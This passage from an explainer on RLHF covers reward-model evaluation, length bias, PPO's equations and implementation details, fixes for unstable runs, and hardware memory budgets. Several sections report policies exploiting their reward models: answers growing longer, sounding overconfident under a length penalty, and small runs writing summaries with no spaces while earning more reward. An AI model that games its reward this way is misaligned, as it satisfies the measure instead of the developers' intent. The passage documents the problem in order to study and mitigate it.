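To measure accuracy, developers hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer annotators chose. Meta's helpfulness model averaged 63 per cent on helpfulness, with 81 per cent where annotators had called their choice significantly better and 55 per cent where they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. GPT-4, which Meta simply asked to pick the better answer, agreed with the annotators on 59 per cent of comparisons overall.

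Disagreement between annotators keeps these figures well below 100 per cent. If 73 per cent of annotators prefer response A to response B, a reward model that always ranks A first will match only 73 per cent of their choices. InstructGPT's reward models predicted annotators' choices about as often as annotators agreed with each other. Meta's researchers argue that accuracy on clear-cut pairs matters most for improving the policy.

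*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids the problem by testing on questions where some answers are objectively wrong. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. Its six domains include factual accuracy, mathematics and precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. In five of the domains, the reward model scores four answers and gets credit if the one correct answer scores highest, so guessing earns 25 per cent. The best model tested, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1. It scored 98 on recognising answers that stay on topic, but only 66 on precise instructions.

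### What the engineer has to choose

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models to see which decisions mattered. The table gives the best result for several starting models, all trained on the same two combined sets of comparisons.

| Starting model | Average score on *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 |
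| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after supervised fine-tuning | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 |

The starting checkpoint mattered more than size in this range. Moving from the Llama base model to its Instruct version added 7.9 points, while moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 3.3. The starting model's particular strengths also carried over to the reward model. Qwen is strong at mathematics, and the reward model built on it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama one on mathematics. Meta started from its own chat model because a reward model with less knowledge than the policy might favour invented facts.

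One training set of 80,000 comparisons helped reward models most with safety and staying on topic, and another of 270,000 helped with factual accuracy. Training on both gave the best average score for every starting model.

Engineers usually take the score from the last token of the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so only its internal state at the end reflects the whole answer. The code pads shorter answers to a common length, so it has to find the last real token or it will score the padding. Some reward models for reasoning give a score at every token or after every step, but they need labels that mark answers or steps as correct.

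The usual advice is to train for one epoch, or one pass through the data. Meta found that longer training led to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples but does worse on new ones. However, eight of the 18 best models listed by Malik and colleagues had trained for two epochs, and reward models trained for more than one epoch did not do worse in reinforcement learning, so a team has to test the number of epochs on its own data.

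The standard loss requires a winner, so an engineer has to decide how to handle ties. They can drop tied pairs, or count each as half a win for both answers, which makes the loss smallest when the scores are equal. *RewardBench 2* tests how reward models handle ties with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the right answers. Otherwise, the policy has a stronger incentive to say "red" instead of "green" than to avoid saying "brown".

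The loss can also account for how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, a score difference of 1 is treated as zero, which raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69. The margin improved accuracy on clear-cut pairs, but Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the training data grew.

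When annotators rank nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so a model trained on shuffled pairs processes it eight times per epoch and overfits. For InstructGPT, OpenAI put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch and averaged their losses, so that a ranking of nine counted no more than a ranking of four. Another option is to treat the whole ranking as a series of choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. The developers of the Starling models used this method.

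### From benchmark score to trained policy

A reward model's benchmark score is useful to a developer if it predicts how good the final policy will be. Malik and colleagues tested this for two uses of a reward model. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. The correlation between benchmark score and test results was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

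Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less accurately. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu policy with PPO under 17 reward models. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results. They were trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct rather than Tulu, although both descend from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

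Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and rerun it from their own checkpoint. Developers would then have to pay to train a new reward model for every new family of policies. However, the evidence comes from one small policy, and Chang and colleagues at Amazon improved their own policy with a downloaded reward model.

Other researchers have found that benchmark scores are a weak guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on a benchmark built around individual users' preferences match both best-of-N and PPO results more closely. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a set of training experiments on reasoning models, how easily the policy could exploit the reward model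 mattered more than the reward model's benchmark score. A common exploit is to write longer answers.

### Length bias

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from longer answers. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, PPO increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared rewards only among answers of similar length, 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained. The share that remained was 27 per cent on a set of conversations and 53 per cent on technical questions.

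The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary PPO. The judges were not simply choosing longer answers, since the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of the time. Training for length under a KL penalty seems to have made answers more descriptive as well as longer.

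Annotators preferred the longer WebGPT answer only 56 per cent of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues found that the model learned little from most comparisons and made confident predictions mainly on a small set of easy ones, where length was a good predictor of the preferred answer.

Removing the bias towards longer answers was difficult because length also carries real information. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. The same method worked well on technical questions, where answers shrank from 257 to 148 tokens and judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57 per cent of the time. Deducting points for length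 stopped the policy from learning at all on two of the three datasets.

Later methods try to separate length from quality. *CoLD* (2025), which studies the same bias in models that score mathematical reasoning, describes several. One trains a separate component to absorb the effect of length, and another estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales rewards within each group of answers to a prompt. Under GRPO, a variant of PPO, Qwen3-8B's answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, they grew only to 1,178, and the score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 92.8. A larger reward model can also help. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, answers grew longer with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

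A correction for length can shorten answers but make them worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that deducted up to 8 points per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with open answers, fell from 56 to 41 per cent, and the policy expressed more confidence in its answers. Neither the drop in accuracy nor the rise in confidence occurred without the penalty. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, so the policy gained reward by sounding sure.

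They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction succeeded or moved the bias elsewhere, because the policy will write different answers after the correction. Developers therefore have to run at least a short trial of the next stage of the pipeline, optimising a policy against the corrected reward model, and then check its answers for length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all the evidence needed.

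### Two reward models in Llama 2

The conflict between helpfulness and safety also led Meta to train two reward models, since a single model would have had to learn contradictory preferences. The two shared a design but were trained on different data. The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data. The safety model learned from safety comparisons with 10 per cent helpfulness data mixed in, which improved its accuracy when both answers were safe.

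Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so Meta wrote a rule for choosing between the two scores, which both ran from 0 to 1. Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. For example, if an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.9 with a safety score of 0.4, but only 0.1 with a safety score of 0.1. Meta then converted the reward back to an unbounded score (2.2 and −2.2 in these two cases) and whitened it.

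On Meta's safety test, 89 per cent of the answers that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55 per cent of all unsafe answers scored below it. Training on comparisons does not fix the absolute level of a model's scores, so the right threshold varies between models. A team that retrains its safety model has to check the threshold again.

A change of domain can make a reward model nearly useless. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model, matched 76 per cent of the choices in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset but only 53 per cent of the choices Meta's annotators made on helpfulness. A team moving to a new domain needs comparisons from that domain and a new mix of old and new data. If the policy changes, the team has to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons and renormalise its scores. It can reuse the loss function and most of the training code in both cases.

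### Reward models that write critiques

A newer kind of reward model, called a generative reward model, writes a critique of the answers before giving its verdict. The critique takes extra computation, but it lets developers check the stated reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but its critique gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists.

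RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a general language model, had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on tests of general ability, mathematics, science and coding, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

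Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. A stricter score, which required both the right verdict and sound reasons, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The sample was small and included models that the researchers had trained to give sound reasons, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The stricter score also relied on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which reasons were sound.

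Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, rewarding it only when its verdict was right and its reasons matched a reference critique. A policy that averaged 53.9 across eight tests before RLHF reached 61.7 with this reward model and 59.4 with one trained on verdicts alone. Using Qwen3-14B as the reward model without extra training raised the average to 59.1, two-thirds of the full gain. The method adds work because Gemini 3 Pro had to write the reference critiques and a third model had to compare critiques during training.

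## Tuning the reinforcement learning step

Once developers have a reward model, they can start reinforcement learning. The classic pipeline uses PPO, an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it remains an important baseline in open-source work. Its equations take up only a few lines, but whoever writes the code has many choices to make.

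### One PPO update

An update starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates an answer to each, and the reward model scores the finished answers. The table shows the numbers for one very short answer, in which the policy continues the prompt "usually" with a comma, "he" and "would". The log-probabilities (natural logarithms of the tokens' probabilities) and the score of 0.4 come from an illustration in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), while the value model's predictions are invented.

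| | comma | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −3.32 | −5.00 | −3.87 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −3.65 | −5.04 | −3.23 |
| Difference | −0.33 | −0.04 | 0.64 |
| Reward model's score | – | – | 0.40 |
| Reward after the KL penalty | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Value model's prediction before the token | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Advantage | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

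The KL penalty comes first. For each token $t$, the software subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, which gives a difference $k_t$. The token's reward is

$$r_t = -\beta k_t, \qquad\text{or, for the last token,}\qquad r_T = r(x,y) - \beta k_T$$

With $\beta$ at 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's 2019 code, the reward for "would" is 0.40 − 0.15 × 0.64 = 0.30. The penalty lowers this reward because the policy gives the token almost twice the probability that the reference model does. The policy makes the comma less likely than the reference model does, so the penalty becomes a small bonus of 0.05. The three rewards add up to 0.36, which is the score minus the penalty on the whole answer. The RLHF objective is the average of such sums over many answers.

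The reward model's score arrives only at the end, so PPO needs a way to divide the credit among the tokens. It uses the value model, which predicts the reward still to come before each token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

$V_t$ is the value model's prediction before token $t$, and it is zero after the last token. $\delta_t$ is how much better or worse the result at that token was than the value model predicted. The advantage $A_t$ is $\delta_t$ plus a share of the later $\delta$ values. $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and RLHF code usually sets it to 1, which means no discount. $\lambda$ is usually 0.95. A lower $\lambda$ gives more weight to the value model's predictions, which are less noisy than actual scores but may be wrong. For "would", the advantage is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. For "he", $\delta$ is 0.01 + 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.09,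 and adding 0.95 × 0.20 gives an advantage of 0.10.

PPO then adjusts the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. PPO tries to increase the average over all tokens of

$$\min(\rho_t,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t \ \text{ if } A_t \ge 0, \qquad \max(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon)\,A_t \ \text{ if } A_t < 0$$

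Cutting the ratio off at these limits is called clipping, and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. Every ratio starts at 1. As training makes "would" more likely, the expression for that token grows from 0.20 to 0.24 and stops growing once the ratio reaches 1.2, so raising the probability further on this batch has no benefit. For a token with a negative advantage, lowering the probability has no further benefit once the ratio falls to 0.8. PPO clips the ratio because the advantages were calculated for answers from the older version of the policy and become less reliable as the policy changes.

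Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so developers usually make several passes over each batch. They train the value model on the same batch, using its old prediction plus the advantage as the target. Before "would", that target is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, which is the reward that followed. The updated policy then writes a new batch of answers.

### Choices that the equations leave open

In the Hugging Face study, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra set out to reproduce the code OpenAI released with its 2019 paper. They first had to run the original, which was written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, and ran on only one type of Amazon server, with eight graphics processors (GPUs). Their code, in the newer library PyTorch, eventually gave learning curves nearly identical to the original's on the cheerful and descriptive writing tasks.

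It did not work as well for summarisation. A single run took almost four days and would cost about 3,000 dollars at Amazon's price. The reward went up, but the policy overfitted, and the researchers struggled to reproduce the copying that Ziegler and colleagues had reported. They left summarisation out of the study because training was "time-consuming and brittle".

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues using Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They list 25 implementation details, of which only six are about PPO itself. The others concern the data, the software and the earlier training stages.

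One of the six is whitening, the rescaling that Meta applied to its reward scores for *Llama 2*. PPO code, including OpenAI's from 2019, usually applies it to the advantages in each batch, which keeps update sizes steady when one batch scores higher than another. Because whitening subtracts the average, it can also reverse the direction of an update. If the three advantages in the table were the whole batch, whitening would turn 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20 into roughly 0, −1.2 and 1.2. PPO would then make "he" less likely, although its original advantage was positive.

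OpenAI's code also whitened the rewards, but it added the average back. Without this, every token's reward would shift by the same amount, so an answer's total reward would depend on its length. Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening on summaries and found that it made them shorter, and that GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose them less often. Among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so the researchers call the step optional.

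The reward model's output is meaningful only at the end-of-text token, so a summary that reaches the length limit without one has no valid score. According to Huang and colleagues' reconstruction, OpenAI gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1. In the 2019 style tasks, it gave the same reward to any continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens.

Scoring unfinished answers at −1 penalizes them only if finished answers usually score higher. Huang and colleagues shifted their reward models' scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which puts −1 below that average. Even so, their largest reward model gave one finished summary from a supervised model −3.4, so an unfinished one would have scored higher. A team that uses −1 without shifting its scores could reward the policy for never stopping.

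A related mistake can happen during supervised fine-tuning, where many programs pad short answers with the end-of-text token and then exclude all padding from training. That also excludes the real end-of-text token, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues therefore use a separate padding token.

In the 2019 code, the weights in the value model's output layer started at zero, so the model initially predicted zero everywhere. Stiennon and colleagues, and later Huang and colleagues, started the value model from a copy of the reward model. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course that bad early predictions make the advantages noisy and the first updates chaotic. Starting from the supervised model with a random output layer is cheaper but less stable. Many teams therefore train the value model for a while before updating the policy.

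Other choices keep the probabilities comparable. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, must be off. Otherwise the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time, and the ratios are not 1 even before the first update. Temperature controls how random the policy's choices are. If the policy writes its answers at a temperature of 0.7, the software must also calculate the log-probabilities at 0.7. When Hugging Face didn't do this in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

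The strangest detail is in the optimiser, the algorithm that changes the parameters. Both reproductions used versions of Adam, which divides each step by a running measure of recent gradients (the directions and sizes of the suggested changes). It adds a small constant to the divisor, so that a very small gradient does not cause a huge step. TensorFlow adds the constant $c$ as it is. PyTorch in effect adds

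$$c\,\sqrt{1-b^{\,s}}$$

where $s$ is the number of steps taken so far and $b$ is usually 0.999. At the first step the square root is about 0.03, so PyTorch's constant is some 30 times smaller than TensorFlow's and its early steps can be larger. The difference disappears as training goes on.

Hugging Face compared PyTorch's and TensorFlow's versions of Adam on the same prompts, answers and rewards. Early in training, the ratio went outside the clipping range for 2.0 per cent of tokens with PyTorch's version and 0.46 per cent with TensorFlow's. The approximate KL divergence between successive policies was six times as large with PyTorch's. Using TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch brought both figures close to the original. The final results were similar for the smallest GPT-2 model, but with the largest, GPT-2 XL, the KL divergence from the reference model rose as high as 17.5 in one run, against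 a target of 6.

Huang and colleagues needed very little tuning once their 25 details were in place. Stiennon and colleagues had searched separately at each training stage for a good learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The reproduction used a rate of 0.000003 for all three stages and model sizes. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. Longer summaries won more often, but PPO beat supervised fine-tuning at every length.

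The smallest model was less reliable. Huang and colleagues trained each size four times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter policies learned to write summaries with no spaces between the words. GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human-written summaries less than 20 per cent of the time, although both runs reached a higher penalised reward than the other two. A weak reward model is probably part of the reason, since the reward models at this size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of comparisons, while the larger ones agreed on 73 and 77 per cent. But the other two runs used the same settings and did not collapse.

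### The same sensitivity in simulated robots

Reinforcement learning was known for this kind of behaviour before anyone applied it to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested four published algorithms, including PPO, on simulated robots. They varied the network's size and activation functions, the scale of the reward, the random seed, the task and the codebase.

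PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, when the policy network had two layers of 64 units, but only 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. The larger network's updates were on average 33 times as large, measured by KL divergence, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that a different learning rate or clipping range might have compensated. Enlarging the value network instead, in the same way, hardly changed the score, which was 2,704. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on another task in three codebases.

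They also ran TRPO ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test put the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at 0.0016. This was a problem for the field because none of the papers that Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used more than five seeds, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out. The problem persists with newer software. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a robot simulator that removes other sources of randomness. Five PPO runs with the same seed gave the same learning curve, but five runs with different seeds still varied widely.

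Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked how much of PPO's success came from PPO. They found nine additions in OpenAI's standard code that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as scaling the rewards and clipping the value model's predictions. They then tested four of these in every combination. Reward scaling, the way the network's weights are initialised and a gradually falling learning rate were each necessary for the best scores. Finally, they compared PPO and TRPO with and without such additions:

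| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions raised PPO's scores by 17 to 20 per cent. Switching from TRPO to PPO usually made less difference, and TRPO with the additions scored highest on Humanoid. The additions also mattered more than clipping, supposedly PPO's main innovation. PPO with the additions but no clipping beat PPO with clipping but no additions on all three tasks.

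Engstrom and colleagues also explain that clipping is a weak limit because every ratio starts at 1, so the first step on a batch is the same as it would be without clipping. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the optimiser, and one large step can carry a ratio well past the limit. In their runs, the largest ratios consistently exceeded it. This also happened in Hugging Face's comparison of the two versions of Adam, where the limit was 1.2 and the largest ratio reached 1.81 with PyTorch's version. The optimiser therefore largely determines how far the policy moves, even with clipping, which isn't obvious from the formula alone.

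It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. The robots' policies were tiny networks that started from random weights and had to learn everything from the reward. A language model starts RLHF able to write a decent answer, and the KL penalty keeps it near that starting point. The collapse from 2,790 to 61 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone moves an RLHF recipe to a larger model. Huang and colleagues did that without changing the learning rate, and the larger models did better. The findings about seeds and hidden code details apply more directly, since the two reproductions of OpenAI's work ran into both problems.

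### Techniques for runs that collapse

By 2023, researchers were collecting fixes specific to RLHF. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) introduced PPO-max, a version of PPO designed for more stable training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still mentions PPO-max when discussing PPO, although much of the work it covers has moved on to other algorithms.

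*Nemotron-Cascade*, from December 2025, recommends three more recent fixes and gives some evidence on when they help. Nvidia's researchers used GRPO, which has no value model. In early experiments, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the runs tended to collapse.

The first is the KL penalty. The second changes how the software averages over tokens. Suppose a batch has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 900. If every token counts equally, the long answer has 90 per cent of the influence on the update. If the software first averages within each answer, the two have equal influence. Researchers usually recommend counting every token equally for long chains of reasoning, but in unstable RLHF runs, averaging within each answer first helped to stop answers from getting longer.

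The third technique limits extreme rewards. The scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model have no upper or lower bound, so one mistaken score can dominate an update. For each group of answers to a prompt, the researchers whiten the scores (subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation) and apply the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 while preserving the order of the scores. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 10, the last ends up with about 0.94 and the first with about −0.69.

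Training stayed stable for 350 steps with a KL penalty and equal weight for every token. Weighting every answer equally instead extended that to 550 steps, and limiting the rewards extended it to 950. The KL penalty was the same in all three runs, so the improvement came from the other two changes.

The longer runs improved some scores but not others. The score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 46.6 to 48.7 and then 50.8 as the runs got longer. After a correction for style, including answer length, it rose from 43.1 to 46.6 and then fell to 45.8. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems was 52.6 per cent with the shortest run and 51.2 per cent with the longest. So the last 400 steps may have improved the style of the answers more than their content.

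With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the techniques made almost no difference. A run with all three scored 90.0 on ArenaHard, while a run with none scored 91.0 and also did slightly better in mathematics. *Nemotron-Cascade* therefore advises developers to use the techniques only when training shows signs of instability. The advice is sensible, but the researchers also used a different and stronger policy with the large reward model, so the better reward model may not fully explain the stability.

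### Very small models

Small models are a good test of a recipe's robustness because they leave less room for error. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters on children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia text. Each of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset went through supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO.

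Haque and colleagues found three ways in which training failed. In the first, the program generated answers, calculated the loss and ran to the end without changing the policy. They were training adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a model so that they can leave the original ones unchanged. Some versions of a standard library silently marked the adapters as untrainable when PPO began. The team solved this by merging the old adapter into the model and attaching a new one.

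The second failure came from rounding. To save memory, developers often store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The log-probabilities of "he" in the earlier example, −4.998 and −5.041, become −5 and −5.031 in this format, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.043 to 0.031. PPO calculates its ratios by raising e to the power of such differences. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, Haque and colleagues saw ratios of more than a million in the first few steps. They switched all of PPO's calculations to a 32-bit format.

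In the third, extreme rewards pushed the policy into writing nonsense. To fix this, they whitened and capped the rewards, skipped any small batch whose average ratio was above 5, and went back to the last saved parameters if an update produced an invalid number.

A test on the smallest model showed that the fixes were needed. With the ordinary adapter code, the reward did not change. When the researchers manually made the adapter trainable but used no reference model, the run failed on the first small batch. With all the fixes, the run completed its 250 steps, but the reward ended slightly lower than before PPO.

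Of the fifteen combinations, three improved by a statistically significant amount, one got significantly worse and the rest showed no clear change. Haque and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how fluent the model is after supervised fine-tuning. They measure this by perplexity, where a value of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. They advise against using PPO on a small model with a perplexity above 20.

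Their own results support the rule in only one direction. None of the seven combinations above 20 improved noticeably, but of the eight below it, the three trained on news articles did not improve either. The researchers' explanation is that the reward model must also be able to tell good text from bad. The reward models in this study were trained on crude, artificial pairs in which the worse text was cut off, had its sentences shuffled or belonged to a different prompt. The same reward models also scored the results, no human readers checked them, and each combination ran with only one seed. The three failures are probably more useful to other developers than the threshold.

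### Which settings carry over

There is a fair case that good defaults now exist and that most of the tricks are optional. Huang and colleagues used the same settings for models that differed sevenfold in size. Haque and colleagues did no tuning for individual models, apart from giving larger models larger adapters, and none of their fifteen runs collapsed. Their settings are also close to the ranges in Lambert's lecture:

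| Setting | Lambert's typical range | Huang and colleagues | Haque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping range $\varepsilon$ | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Learning rate, in millionths | 1–5 | 3 | 5 |
| Answers or prompts per batch | 256–1,024 | 512 | 32 |
| KL penalty $\beta$ | 0.01–0.1 | 0.05 | Adjusted during training |

The clipping range and $\lambda$ barely vary, and a team can reasonably leave them unchanged. Both are pure ratios, so their meaning doesn't depend on the reward model's scale. The learning rate varies by a factor of five at most. But Lambert labels his figures as illustrations and "not universal defaults", and some working recipes fall outside them. For example, Huang and colleagues gave the value model's loss a weight of 0.1, below Lambert's range of 0.5 to 1.0.

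Settings that depend on the scale of the reward, most importantly $\beta$, carry over badly from one reward model to another. In the summarisation reproduction, the standard deviation of the reward models' scores was 1.7 for the 1-billion-parameter models, 1.4 for the middle size and 1.9 for the largest. The same $\beta$ of 0.05 therefore restrained the largest policy less, relative to the scores, than the middle one. This caused no trouble there, but in Haque and colleagues' study the spread of scores differed almost fourfold between combinations. The reward for unfinished answers also depends on the scale of the scores, so it carries over badly too.

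OpenAI's 2019 code adjusted $\beta$ during training. The developer chose a target for the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and the code slowly raised $\beta$ when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below. The target doesn't depend on the reward model's scale, but it does depend on the length of the answers, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. OpenAI's target of 6 applied to whole continuations of 24 tokens, or 0.25 per token. Haque and colleagues also used 6 but describe it as an average per token. If that description is accurate, their target was 24 times looser per token than OpenAI's and can have done little to restrain the policy.

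Code details need less repeated work than settings, because once a library ends answers correctly, turns off dropout and starts the value model from the reward model, every team that uses it benefits. Libraries can also spread mistakes this way, as happened with the frozen adapters and the change in Adam. Lambert regards silent errors like these, where the program keeps running, as the hardest bugs in reinforcement learning for language models. His examples include training the policy on the words of the prompt, and using outdated log-probabilities as the current ones, which keeps the ratios near 1 so that clipping never takes effect.

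PPO's clipping links batch size to the size of the steps the policy takes, so a team with fewer GPUs can't just use smaller batches and adjust the learning rate to match. Smaller batches also make the updates noisier, which matters more than in supervised training because the policy learns from its own randomly sampled answers. Lambert considers a larger batch one of the cheapest ways to stabilize an RLHF run, and more effective than most adjustments to other settings.

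## Running the models together on hardware

Supervised fine-tuning trains one model on existing text, whereas PPO uses four models and needs one of them, the policy, to generate new text at every step. PPO trains the policy and the value model and keeps the reward model and the reference model frozen. Any of the four may be too big for one GPU, so a team has to split each model across several GPUs and pass text, scores and parameters between the groups. Older reinforcement learning software was little help because, according to *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), it handled neural networks of at most a few hundred megabytes.

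### Fitting four models into memory

Storing a parameter in a 16-bit format takes 2 bytes. Training it takes about 16: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the Adam optimiser, which keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of the parameter and two 4-byte running averages. For four models with 7 billion parameters each, the sum is:

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 16 | 112 GB |
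| Value model (trained) | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reference model (frozen) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |

Supervised fine-tuning of the same policy would need only the first 112 GB. Lambert's figure of 56 GB for four such models covers only the stored parameters.

Four GPUs with 80 GB each could hold the 252 GB and have 68 GB left. That space has to hold activations (the intermediate results that training keeps) and the generation cache, which lets the model write each new token without reprocessing all the earlier ones. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token. A prompt and answer totaling 2,048 tokens need about 1 GB, so generating about 60 answers at once would nearly fill the remaining space.

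Teams can save GPU memory by moving the optimiser's data to the computer's ordinary memory, which frees 168 of the 252 GB but makes data transfers slower. They can also use a smaller reward model. In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 350-million-parameter reward model. Other teams pair a 7-billion-parameter policy with 70-billion-parameter value and reward models, hoping for better judgements. The value model alone then needs 1,120 GB.

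### One training step as a schedule

On hardware, a PPO update has four stages: generating answers, scoring them with the other three models, training, and copying the policy's new weights to wherever the next answers will come from. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, timed these stages for 1,024 prompts:

| Stage | 7 billion parameters, 16 GPUs | 70 billion parameters, 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
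| Generate answers | 263 s (56%) | 2,253 s (50%) |
| Score them | 33 s (7%) | 323 s (7%) |
| Train | 171 s (36%) | 1,801 s (40%) |
| Copy weights | 4 s (1%) | 112 s (2%) |
| Total | 471 s | 4,489 s |

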